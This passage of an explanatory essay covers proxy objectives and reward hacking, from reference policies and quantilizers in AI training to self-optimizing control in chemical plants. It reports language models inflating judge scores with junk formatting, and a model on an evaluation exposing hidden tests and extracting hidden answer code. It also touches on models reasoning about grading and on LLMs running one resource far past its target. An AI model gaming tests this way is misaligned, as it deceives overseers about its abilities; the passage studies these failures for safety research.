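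In practice, resets did better than any fixed penalty tested. When summarising Reddit posts, a small model trained with a fixed penalty beat the human-written summaries 62.2% of the time, as scored by a gold reward model. With resets, this rose to 78.1%. Resets clearly helped three of four models and made almost no difference to the fourth. The simple theory predicts no advantage, so the improvement must come from what happens during training.

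Ackermann and colleagues suggest that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the proxy score, where a slightly different answer would score much lower. Long training between resets seems to settle on broader peaks, where the scorer is more accurate. Their second alternative, gradient regularisation, targets these broader peaks directly by penalising steep changes in the average score as training adjusts the model's parameters.

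Their most striking test used grade-school mathematics problems. A second language model, acting as judge, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. These are the percentages of test problems that the trained models solved.

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No protection | 20.7 | 1.9 |
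| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without protection, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In the runs that Ackermann and colleagues examined, the judge's ratings rose sharply while the model filled its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The figures for the smaller model are averages over three runs, and those for the larger model have no error range.

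When a simple rule checked the answers instead of a judge, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy lowered performance. The smaller model solved 52.1% of problems without the penalty and 44.2% with it. As the score gets better, staying close to the reference policy goes from helping to hurting. Gradient regularisation did best in this test too, with 56.2%.

The theory behind gradient regularisation is less secure than the results. It assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among separate words. The method also offers no protection when a broad region of bad answers scores highly, and it could steer training towards that region. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen but warn that it could.

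A reference policy can also help to correct the score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts with a flawed, hand-written score. In traffic control, for example, rewarding high average speed can lead a system to block the on-ramps to a motorway. The method trains a system on the flawed score, and people then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. Where people prefer the reference policy but the trained system scores higher, the method mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The reference policy need not be especially good, because it is there to provide a contrast. On a set of standard test problems for reward exploitation, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a score from scratch.

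### When the score comes from a test

For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace learned scorers with automatic checks, such as unit tests that run a program and compare its output with the expected result. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that these checks are objective but narrow. If a checker tests only the final answer, a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning receive the same reward.

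Even an accurate check can distort training when it is one of several rewards. Ackermann and colleagues gave the smaller model separate rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Without regularisation, the model got better at formatting, which is easier, but solved fewer problems than the regularised model.

A capable system may also interfere with the check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks that people have also completed.

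METR (2026) counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In some cases the model submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

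| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

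This case resembles the heating element on the thermometer, because the model could change the reading without doing what the reading stood for. It differs from an overoptimisation curve because no optimiser was raising METR's score during the test. METR used outside evidence, including other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

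METR expects that prompts and exact task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so a low rate under one set of instructions is weak evidence about the rate under another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents a later model, describes a similar limit on its own safety tests. A September revision added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded.

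In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. One new task was to design an evaluation that METR could use. METR's researchers scored the results themselves and found none useful.

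## Is it safer to hold a proxy at a reference value than to maximise it?

A system that maximises a proxy tends to exploit flaws that produce extreme scores. If the system instead has to hold the score at a reference value, extreme scores count as errors and are no longer rewarded. The designer does not need to know in advance what might cause them.

### Asking for a score of 2

In the earlier example, ordinary outcomes scored 0, good ones 2 and exploits 6, while their values were 0, 2 and −10. Suppose the optimiser now multiplies their starting probabilities by exp(−*s*(2 − *M*)²) instead of exp(*sM*). Good outcomes have no error, ordinary ones have a squared error of 4, and exploits 16. The table shows the mean of *V*. The two objectives use different units, so a row does not compare equal amounts of optimisation.

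| Strength *s* | Maximise *M* | Hold *M* at 2 | Hold *M* at 2, with a cheap exploit that also scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1.26 | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −9.56 | 1.99 | 1.14 |
| 5 | −10.00 | 2.00 | −5.20 |

With the reference, mean *V* rises towards 2 and stays there. The designer doesn't have to set the reference exactly, because any value between 1 and 4 is closer to 2 than to any other score. If the reference is above 4, the exploits' scores are closest to it, and a regulator with a reference too high to reach behaves much like a maximiser.

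The last column adds a new kind of exploit, which scores 2, has a value of −10 and makes up one outcome in 1,000. The reference does not separate it from a good outcome. If nothing else separated them, strong optimisation would leave the two in their original ratio of 99 good outcomes to 1 new exploit, and mean *V* would approach 1.88. But an optimiser usually has other penalties to minimise. The column assumes that a good outcome takes effort equivalent to one point of error and that the others take none. Mean *V* then peaks at 1.35 and drops below zero at an optimisation strength of about 3. The reference fails for the same reason as it did when warming the sensor took less effort than warming the room.

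### The variance objection

A thermostat responds to the present reading. A planner that predicts the results of its actions has to compare uncertain outcomes, and it usually does so by expected error. For any uncertain reading,

E[(*y* − *r*)²] = (E[*y*] − *r*)² + Var(*y*)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which the planner can eliminate by centring its predictions on *r*. Any reduction in the remaining variance still counts as an improvement. A planner with a modest target can therefore still have a reason to keep acquiring sensors, computers and control over its surroundings.

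Suppose the reading is the average of *N* thermometers, each with an independent error of variance 4. The variance of the average is 4/*N*, so another thermometer always reduces it. If the objective adds a penalty *c* to this variance for each thermometer, the best number is 2/√*c*, which is 20 when *c* is 0.01 but 20,000 when *c* is 0.00000001. This incentive to keep adding thermometers is most serious for a capable system whose objective puts almost no penalty on using resources because it ignores what they are worth to others.

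In the three-outcome example, dropping the variance term and requiring only that the *mean* score equal 2 brings the exploits back. Of all distributions with a mean score of 2, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting probabilities contains 21% exploits, 36% good outcomes and 43% ordinary ones. Its mean *V* is −1.41. The exploits score 6 and the ordinary outcomes score 0, so they offset each other in the mean, and the problem shows up only in the variance of the score, which is 5.1. The variance term kept the exploits out, although it also makes a planner seek certainty.

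### Tolerance bands and satisficing

A tolerance band treats every reading within some distance of *r* as equally good. Suppose readings have a Gaussian distribution centred on *r*, and the band extends 2 degrees either way. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, 4.6% of readings are outside the band. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.006%, and reducing it further gains almost nothing. A planner that minimises the chance of leaving the band would still select actions that make that chance even smaller, unless the disturbances are bounded and the chance can reach zero.

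A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a minimum, so it can stop searching as soon as it finds one. But the rule doesn't rank the acceptable plans, and some of them may be drastic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, raises the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

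### Quantilizers

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, limits how far the system departs from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would likely take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

Within the top fraction, each action becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before. No action's probability rises by more than that. If *p* is the base distribution and *c* the harm an action does, which must never be negative, then

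expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% of the base distribution makes each action at most 10 times as likely, so it causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution would. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Without any information about which actions are harmful, the only way to guarantee the limit is to make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution, where *q* is the fraction used. The best strategy within that limit is to raise the probabilities of the actions with the highest expected utility as far as it allows.

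Applied to the original three outcomes, with *M* as the estimate of utility and exploits as the only harm, quantilization gives the following results.

| Top fraction *q* | Share of exploits | Mean *V* | Harm compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.88 | 10 times |
| 1% | 10% | 0.80 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 100% | −10 | 1,000 times |

The harm reaches Taylor's limit in every row because the exploits have the highest scores. At *q* = 10%, the quantilizer does nearly as well as the reference, and it performs much better against the exploit that scores 2. Even if that exploit ranks above every good outcome, mean *V* is still 1.76. A quantilizer limits the probability of rare actions whatever their scores, while a reference excludes outcomes with unusual scores.

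Best-of-*n* selection has a similar guarantee. It makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as a single draw would, because the answer must be among the *n* samples to be chosen. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program that has learned to produce examples like its training data. A penalty on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee because it does not cap how much more likely any single outcome can become.

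A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on its base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1% might cause one in a thousand. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. After three independent selections from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can be 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximiser only if that action is rare in the base distribution.

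### Several needs at once

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, argue that AI systems should have homeostatic goals, which are another kind of bounded objective. Such a system would keep several quantities within acceptable ranges, as an animal does with its temperature and food intake. Too much of any one quantity is harmful in itself, even before it interferes with the others.

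With a penalty of (*a* − *a*\*)² + (*b* − *b*\*)², where *a*\* and *b*\* are the targets, the smallest penalty *a* can contribute is zero. A surplus of *a* therefore cannot make up for a shortage of *b*, as it could if the objective were to maximise *a* + *b*. The penalty protects only the needs it includes, though an omitted need may still benefit. In the earlier example where exp(*a*) + exp(*b*) ≤ 2, a maximiser of *a* pushed *b* to −10 and beyond for tiny gains in *a*. Holding *a* at 0.49 requires *b* to be no higher than −1. Once *a* reaches 0.49, the regulator gains nothing by pushing *b* lower or by protecting it.

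In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could pursue such goals over many steps. They ran two small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every test, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model received the rules, the current levels and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with the amounts to consume.

In the homeostatic tests, consumption raised a level and random changes moved it up or down. The model could not lower a level that was too high, so it had to wait for it to fall. At every step, a level more than 10 units from its target incurred a penalty of 10 points per unit of deviation. Both models largely succeeded with one level to control. With two independent levels, each model drove one far above its target in some runs, often after behaving sensibly for a while.

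In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption of one resource, 5 units at a time, until it reached 325 units at step 99. The level of that resource was then about 11,000 above its target of 100. Each unit consumed earned one point, so the model gained 325 points at that step but incurred a penalty of more than 100,000.

Another test let the models divide 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing rewards for each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total from step 11 onward and ended with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. Under the test's logarithmic formula, these totals earned about 254 points before the separate penalty for imbalance, while equal totals would have earned about 337. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped but did not eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models that had switched to pursuing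 one objective usually did not recover.

The rewards favoured the intended behaviour, so none of this was proxy failure. A simple rule of consuming just enough to make up each shortfall would have kept both levels close to their targets. The results are therefore little evidence against homeostatic objectives, but they show that describing a setpoint in a prompt does not make a language model a reliable regulator. The prompts also asked the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which, together with the points for consumption, may have encouraged excess.

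Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations for the failures, including that the models imitated their own recent actions or fell back on maximising, but their tests do not distinguish between these. They did most of the work during a hackathon in early 2025, identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often they occurred. Newer models may behave differently.

### Proxy points in training

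A developer can instead build the reference into the training process. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched the real next line. The other was 1 if the reply had the same intent as the real line, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

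To represent the true objective, they averaged six other measures of wording and variety, chosen so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average. A reward's proxy point was the level beyond which the average fell. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded the average during training. Because the rewards were correlated, they then fitted a surface to the average as a function of both rewards and took the thresholds from its highest point. These thresholds worked better than those found from each reward alone. The main runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

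Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting behaviour while holding each average reward, *v*, at its threshold, θ. It gave each reward an adjustable weight, μ, known in optimisation as a Lagrange multiplier, which followed the rule

change in μ ∝ θ − *v*

This is integral action, with the threshold as the reference value and the weight as the controller's action. If the reward overshot the threshold, the weight could become negative, and training would then push the reward back down. A variant with only positive weights could not push the reward down, and its intent reward kept rising past the threshold.

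Moskovitz and colleagues also ran into familiar problems with controllers. They had to limit the size of the weights to keep training stable, and an update rule with too much momentum kept a weight high long after the reward had reached its threshold.

Both variants achieved higher true scores than ordinary training, and the one with negative weights scored slightly higher than the other. A method that penalised the squared distance from the thresholds, using fixed weights, did worse, as did one that maximised the rewards subject to upper limits, which tended to oscillate. Thresholds 10% below the proxy points gave faster early progress but a lower final score, while thresholds 10% above them took training past the point where the rewards were useful. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the best method held up better than ordinary training.

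This evidence comes from one small model on one task, with an artificial measure of quality. The method also needs access to the true score to set the thresholds. Another version searched for thresholds within a single training run, which saved computation but still required measuring the true score repeatedly. The thresholds also apply only to averages. No single reply could have an intent reward of 0.48, so the model met that threshold by matching the intent in about half its replies. With a score that could take extreme values, the same kind of constraint would allow the mixture of sixes and zeros from the three-outcome example.

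Later researchers used proxy points as a baseline and also tried to improve the score itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the approach with a single reward model based on a language model, repeated the search for a proxy point and chose the most conservative result. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to fit the human comparisons while giving low scores to answers that a policy selects for their high scores, and it uses no threshold.

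### What a reference gives up

How much value is lost by stopping at a reference value depends on the errors in the proxy. In an earlier example, half of all outcomes had value 1, half had value 0, and each score was the value plus an independent error. The table gives the average value of outcomes with exactly the score shown.

| Score held at | Gaussian error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
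| 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With power-law errors, a score of 2 is a better sign of value than a score of 20, so holding the proxy at 2 prevents a large loss. With Gaussian errors, stopping at 2 gives up nearly a fifth of the achievable value for no benefit. A designer cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of error is present.

Holding a proxy at a reference value also limits the scale of some failures without preventing them. If the administration in Hanoi had paid for only a fixed number of rats' tails, residents would have had less reason to farm rats in large numbers, but they could still have farmed enough to supply that number. Preventing such failures requires a better choice of what to measure.

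## Which measurement should be held constant when the real objective cannot be measured?

A baker wants a good cake but can't measure its quality while it bakes. The usual method is to hold the oven at 200 degrees for 20 minutes. If the kitchen is cold or the gas pressure is low, the thermostat corrects for it, and the cake comes out close to the best possible.

Process engineers have a method for finding proxies that work as well as the oven's temperature. A chemical plant's owners want to run it at the lowest cost, but the cheapest way to run it changes with the raw materials and the weather, and no instrument measures how far the plant is from that optimum. Controllers can only hold quantities such as a temperature, a pressure or a ratio of flows. The engineers therefore look for a quantity they can hold constant to keep the cost near its minimum as conditions change.

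Morari and two colleagues described this aim in 1980 as finding a function of the plant's variables which, when held constant, "leads automatically to the optimal adjustments of the manipulated variables". Few engineers took up the idea. According to Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, one reason is that their only example was an easy one, in which the plant ran best at its limits. The engineer then keeps the plant at those limits, as a driver in a hurry on a straight road keeps to the speed limit. Choosing what to hold constant is harder when the best operating point lies between the limits, as the best speed does on a winding road.

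Skogestad, a chemical engineer in Norway, made two changes. He asked for an acceptable loss instead of a perfect result, and he allowed for the error with which a real controller holds its variable. He called the approach self-optimizing control, although the controller itself does no optimising. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala explain in *Self-Optimizing Control* that the name refers to the choice of variable. Engineers use a model to study the best operation in advance, and an ordinary controller then holds the chosen variable constant. The main alternative, real-time optimisation, recalculates the best reference values every few hours while the plant is running.

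### Two sources of loss

Let *J*(*u*, *d*) be the true cost when the controller's action is *u* and the disturbance is *d*, and let *J*\*(*d*) be the lowest cost possible under that disturbance. The loss is

*L* = *J*(*u*, *d*) − *J*\*(*d*)

Poor raw materials raise both terms, so they do not count as a loss in themselves.

Suppose the controller holds a quantity *c* at the reference value *r*, so that a sensor error *n* leaves its true value at *r* − *n*. Let *c*\*(*d*) be the value of *c* at the best operating point. Near that point the cost curve is roughly a parabola, which gives

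*L* ≈ ½ *J*″ × ((*r* − *n* − *c*\*(*d*)) / *G*)²

where *J*″ is the curvature of the cost as the action changes, and *G* is the change in *c* per unit of action. Loss can arise because the disturbance moves *c*\* while *r* stays where it was. It can also arise because the error *n* keeps *c* away from *r*, even when *r* is right.

Skogestad gives four rules for choosing *c*:

1. The best value of *c* should hardly change when disturbances occur, so that a constant *r* stays close to it.
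2. *c* should be easy to measure and control accurately, which keeps *n* small.
3. *c* should respond strongly to the action. Doubling *G* cuts the loss from a given error to a quarter.
4. If there are several actions, the chosen variables should be independent of one another. A controller that holds both *u*₁ + *u*₂ and *u*₁ + 1.01*u*₂ would respond to an error of 0.01 in one of them by moving each action by a whole unit.

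These rules can conflict. Skogestad (2003), in *Integration of optimal operation and control*, compared six variables for a simulated distillation column that separates propylene from propane. One was the share of the feed that leaves the top of the column as product. With 65% propylene in the feed, the best share is about 64%. If the propylene falls to 50%, drawing off 64% at the required 99.5% purity would take more propylene than the feed contains.

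Another candidate was the amount of liquid returned to the top of the column per unit of feed. Holding this ratio constant worked very well against disturbances, and Skogestad chose it even though the cost was rather sensitive to errors in holding it. The composition of the bottom product was also a good candidate in theory, but instruments that measure composition continuously are often expensive and unreliable.

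### Pace, speed or heart rate

A sprinter runs 100 metres at maximum effort. A marathon runner has to choose an effort below the maximum and cannot tell during the race whether it will give the best time. *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) considers what such a runner could hold constant.

Staying a metre behind the leader fails if the leader is too fast or if the runner is alone. Constant speed is a poor choice on a hilly course, because the best speed is lower uphill and the runner may be unable to maintain the chosen one. Keeping heart rate constant automatically slows the runner uphill. By the first rule, heart rate is the better variable because a slope changes the best heart rate less than it changes the best speed. Skogestad also suggests muscle lactate, though this would be much harder to measure during a race.

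He offers no race data for this ranking. He says that without a model of the runner, the only way to find a good variable is to try the alternatives. The example does show why a reference value matters, since a runner who tried to maximise heart rate would be exhausted long before the finish.

### Blending gasoline

In Skogestad's gasoline example, a refinery has to make 1 kg of gasoline per second with an octane number of at least 98 by mixing several streams. The price of stream 1 rises with the amount used, *m*₁, which cannot exceed 0.4 kg/s. The octane number of stream 3, which nobody measures, is normally 95 but can rise to 97. A fourth stream is available but never worth buying.

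| | Octane number | Price ($/kg) | Best flow, stream 3 at 95 | Best flow, stream 3 at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 99 | 0.1(1 + *m*₁) | 0.260 | 0.200 |
| Stream 2 | 105 | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.075 |
| Stream 3 | 95 to 97 | 0.12 | 0.544 | 0.725 |
| Cost per second | | | $0.13724 | $0.12600 |

Two controllers keep the total flow at 1 kg/s and the octane number of the mixture at exactly 98, since any excess octane costs money. The refinery can choose one more quantity to hold constant, at the value that is best when stream 3 has an octane number of 95. The next table shows what happens when that number rises to 97.

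| Quantity held constant | Cost per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ at 0.26 | $0.12636 | $0.00036 |
| *m*₂ at 0.196 | impossible | – |
| *m*₃ at 0.544 | $0.13182 | $0.00582 |
| *m*₁ − 0.496*m*₂ at 0.163 | $0.12600 | 0 |

Holding *m*₂ constant would require a negative flow of stream 1. Holding *m*₃ constant would require 0.441 kg/s of stream 1, which is more than the refinery can get, so the loss in the table for *m*₃ is hypothetical. The loss formula gives the same figure as the table. The curvature *J*″ is 0.2, the best *m*₃ moves by 0.181, and *m*₃ changes by 0.75 for each unit of *m*₁, so *L* = 0.1 × (0.181/0.75)² = 0.0058.

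Holding *m*₁ constant is already a good policy, with a loss of about $11,000 a year on a bill of about $4 million. Holding the combination in the last row constant removes this loss without measuring stream 3's octane number. When that number rises, the blend needs less of stream 2, so the octane controller reduces *m*₂ to 0.06 while *m*₁ is still at 0.26. This raises the combination *m*₁ − 0.496*m*₂ to 0.230, well above its reference value of 0.163. Its controller then reduces *m*₁ until the combination returns to 0.163, which brings *m*₁ to 0.20, the best flow under the new conditions.

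### The null-space condition

The number 0.496 comes from a method described by Alstad and Skogestad (2006), in *The null space method for selecting optimal measurement combinations as controlled variables*. Put all the available readings in a list, *y*, and let *y*\* be the readings at the best operating point. For small disturbances, the best readings move in proportion to the disturbance:

Δ*y*\* = *F* Δ*d*

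The matrix *F* has one row for each reading and one column for each disturbance. The engineer wants a weighted sum of the readings, *c* = *Hy*, with a best value that never moves. Its change is

Δ*c*\* = *H* Δ*y*\* = *HF* Δ*d*

This is zero for every disturbance only if

*HF* = 0

In the refinery, the three flows are the readings. A rise of one octane unit changes their best values by −0.0300, −0.0605 and 0.0905, so the weights must satisfy

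−0.0300*h*₁ − 0.0605*h*₂ + 0.0905*h*₃ = 0

Setting *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₃ = 0 gives *h*₂ = −0.496.

The condition also determines how many readings the engineer needs. Each disturbance imposes one equation on the weights. With as many readings as disturbances, the only solution is usually all zeros. Each action needs its own independent combination, so the number of independent readings must be at least the number of actions plus the number of disturbances. The refinery has one free action and one disturbance, so two flows are enough.

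The same calculation corrects the thermostat whose thermometer sits above the radiator, where *y* = *z* + 0.2*u*. For each degree that *d* falls, the heating should rise by 1 degree, and the thermometer's reading should then rise by 0.2. The best value of *y* − 0.2*u* therefore stays the same when *d* changes, and a controller that reads both the thermometer and the heater's output can keep the room at 20 by holding this combination at 20.

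Measurement errors make zero loss unattainable in practice. Each error acts like another disturbance, and correcting for it would take another measurement, which has its own error. The loss these errors cause is also a basis for choosing between combinations that would otherwise be equally good. For example, holding 3.02*m*₁ + *m*₃ constant also satisfies the condition, but if each flow meter had an independent error of 0.01 kg/s, the average loss would be about twice that from holding *m*₁ − 0.496*m*₂ constant.

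### Why not hold the cost itself?

Holding the cost at its minimum would not work even if the refinery could measure the cost perfectly, as Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes*. At the minimum, *G* in the third rule is zero, because a small change in the action in either direction has almost no effect on the cost. A cost reading that is slightly too high therefore doesn't indicate whether the controller should increase or reduce its action.

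The minimum cost also changes. When stream 3 improves, it falls from $0.137 to $0.126, so a controller that held the cost at $0.137 would waste more than a cent per second. The same problems would affect a controller that held a pupil's or a company's success at a fixed level. The best variable to hold constant is often different from the thing people value, even if they can measure that thing.

### Inflation as a reference value

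Central banks apply a similar strategy to a whole economy. They adjust the interest rate to try to hold inflation at a reference value such as 2.5%. Skogestad takes national output as the true objective and asks whether a constant inflation rate keeps output near its maximum.

The null-space condition suggests that a central bank usually cannot achieve zero loss by holding inflation alone constant. Oil prices, wars, new technology and consumer mood all disturb the economy, and even if consumer mood were the only disturbance, zero loss would require two measurements. Skogestad proposes a corrected target that combines inflation with the interest rate, and possibly with unemployment, consumer spending and investment.

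Suppose, using invented figures, that after a certain shock the best inflation rate is 1 percentage point higher than usual and the best interest rate is 1.5 points higher. Then 1.5 times inflation minus the interest rate has the same best value before and after the shock. If inflation is normally 2.5% and the interest rate 4%, that value is −0.25. After the shock, inflation is 3.5% and the interest rate 5.5%, which again gives −0.25. A central bank that held inflation alone at 2.5% would have to tighten policy too much.

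An inflation target may still be a reasonable choice, because the condition is for zero loss and self-optimizing control requires only that the loss be acceptable. Inflation is probably a better choice than money growth, whose best value shifted when British savers moved into bank deposits after 1971. Skogestad does not estimate the loss from an inflation target, and an estimate would require a model of the economy that people trust.

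### Large disturbances and changing limits

*F* describes small changes around one operating point. This limitation hardly matters in the refinery. The relationship there is slightly curved, although Skogestad calls it exactly linear, and when the octane number is 96, holding the combination constant loses about a ten-millionth of a dollar per second. In other plants, the best operating point may lie close to what he calls "the edge of a cliff", where a small deviation costs far more than the parabola gives.

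A change in the active limits is more serious. If stream 3's octane reached 98.5, the mixture would meet the octane requirement without stream 2, and the cheapest recipe would be 0.1 kg/s of stream 1 and 0.9 kg/s of stream 3. With *m*₂ at zero, the controller would instead hold *m*₁ at 0.163 kg/s, at a loss of $0.0004 per second. The combination that was perfect between 95 and 97 would then be the wrong quantity to hold. Skogestad accepts that a change in the active limits generally requires a different variable or at least a new reference value.

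Zhou and colleagues address both problems by replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network. They use a model of the plant to calculate the best operation under many disturbances, then train the network to predict the best action from the readings. The controlled variable is the actual action minus this prediction, and an ordinary controller holds it at zero. Training gives errors more weight where they would reduce performance more. Two further terms in the training objective favor a variable that responds properly to the action and reaches zero at only one point.

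The main comparison used a simulated reactor in which a varying feed rate leads to three different sets of active limits. Training the network only to match the best actions gave an average loss of 0.0437 and a worst loss of 0.3022. The full method reduced these to 0.0042 and 0.0333 after less than three minutes of computation, while a more direct search for the best variable ran for four days without finding a satisfactory solution. The full method still exceeded the reactor's limits by up to 0.19%. It also assumes noise-free readings, and the proof that a perfect variable exists requires at least as many readings as actions and disturbances combined.

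Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, train a similar network by trial and error. Their simulated reactor never settles, because the temperature of its feed keeps changing at random. The objective depends on how far the valve is open and on a chemical concentration that is hard to measure in real time, so the network receives only two temperatures. Its average reward was −0.84, compared with −0.90 for the method of Zhou and colleagues and −3.23 for a constant jacket temperature. The last comparison is weak, because they had optimised the jacket temperature for a single feed temperature.

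They also propose to keep training the network on the real plant to correct errors in the model. This needs the reward at each step, and the reward includes the concentration, which is hard to measure. In their test, the "real" plant was another simulation with a slightly smaller reactor, where the concentration was available.

### The cost has to be in the model

Both learning methods, like Skogestad's, start from a formula for the true objective. The controller can work without measuring the objective only because the designer has already worked out how it depends on the action and the disturbances.

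Skogestad argues that errors in the model are usually not very important, because engineers use the model to choose a variable, not to run the plant. This is reasonable when some of the model's numbers are wrong, but not when the model omits something that matters. If the formula for loss leaves out pollution, a variable can have zero calculated loss while the plant pollutes a river.

The best reference value also changes when people's wants change. If the price of stream 2 rises from $0.20 to $0.21, the best reference value for *m*₁ − 0.496*m*₂ rises from 0.163 to 0.187. No choice of variable can make this correction automatically, because the new price does not affect the flows until somebody acts on it. Skogestad's remedy is to adjust the reference value whenever prices change. That is easy for a commodity with a published price, but much harder for patients' comfort or pupils' curiosity,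 which have no such price.

### Performance indicators and the people behind them

Companies often manage themselves by key performance indicators, such as energy use per unit of output, the ratio of administrative to production staff, or order response time. Skogestad treats these as controlled variables and warns that minimising them would lead to overspending. For example, a firm that answered every order within a minute would probably employ too many people. He says each indicator has a best value, which companies usually find by comparing themselves with successful competitors.

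This is good advice for most of his examples, but not for accidents per unit of output, because a regulator that held the accident rate constant would respond to an unusually low rate by relaxing safety. It is more sensible to choose a level of spending on safety and welcome any further fall in accidents. Competitors' figures are also an uncertain guide, since a rival may face different disturbances or have chosen its own target value badly.

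The method has a more basic limitation when the readings come from people. Skogestad defines disturbances as changes that the decision-maker cannot affect, and *F* records how the best readings move with them. Employees' responses to an indicator don't fit this definition, because they depend on which indicator is chosen. If a company judges its sales staff by response time, they can answer every order in seconds with an automatic reply. Customers do not get their goods any sooner, and the value of *F* from the company's old records no longer applies.

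The company could in principle treat the automatic replies as another unknown and measure them too. A thermostat with a heating element on its thermometer would work if its controller subtracted the element's warmth, *v*, from the reading, *y*, and held *y* − *v* constant. To make the same correction, the company would need a record of the automatic replies, and sales staff who gain from them have little reason to report them.

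## Can a system tell from its own measurements that the proxy has failed?

A thermostat can correct for a heating element on its thermometer if the element's temperature is known. But often nobody has measured the error, and the only evidence is the loop's record of readings and actions. Control engineers call a hidden quantity observable if that record, together with a correct model of the plant, is enough to calculate it. A constant sensor error is often not observable.

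### Two rooms with identical readings

Suppose a room keeps a fraction *a* of its temperature from one hour to the next, while the heater and the weather add warmth:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *a* · *z*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *d*

*y*ₜ = *z*ₜ + *n*

The controller has the values of *a* and its own heating, *u*. The weather's contribution, *d*, is now an amount per hour, so an unheated room settles at *d*/(1 − *a*). Both *d* and the sensor error, *n*, are constant, but the controller has neither value.

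Let *a* be 0.8. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour and the display is steady at 20. At least two explanations fit.

| | Accurate thermometer | Thermometer 2 degrees low |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature without heating | 5 | 7 |
| Weather's contribution *d* | 1 | 1.4 |
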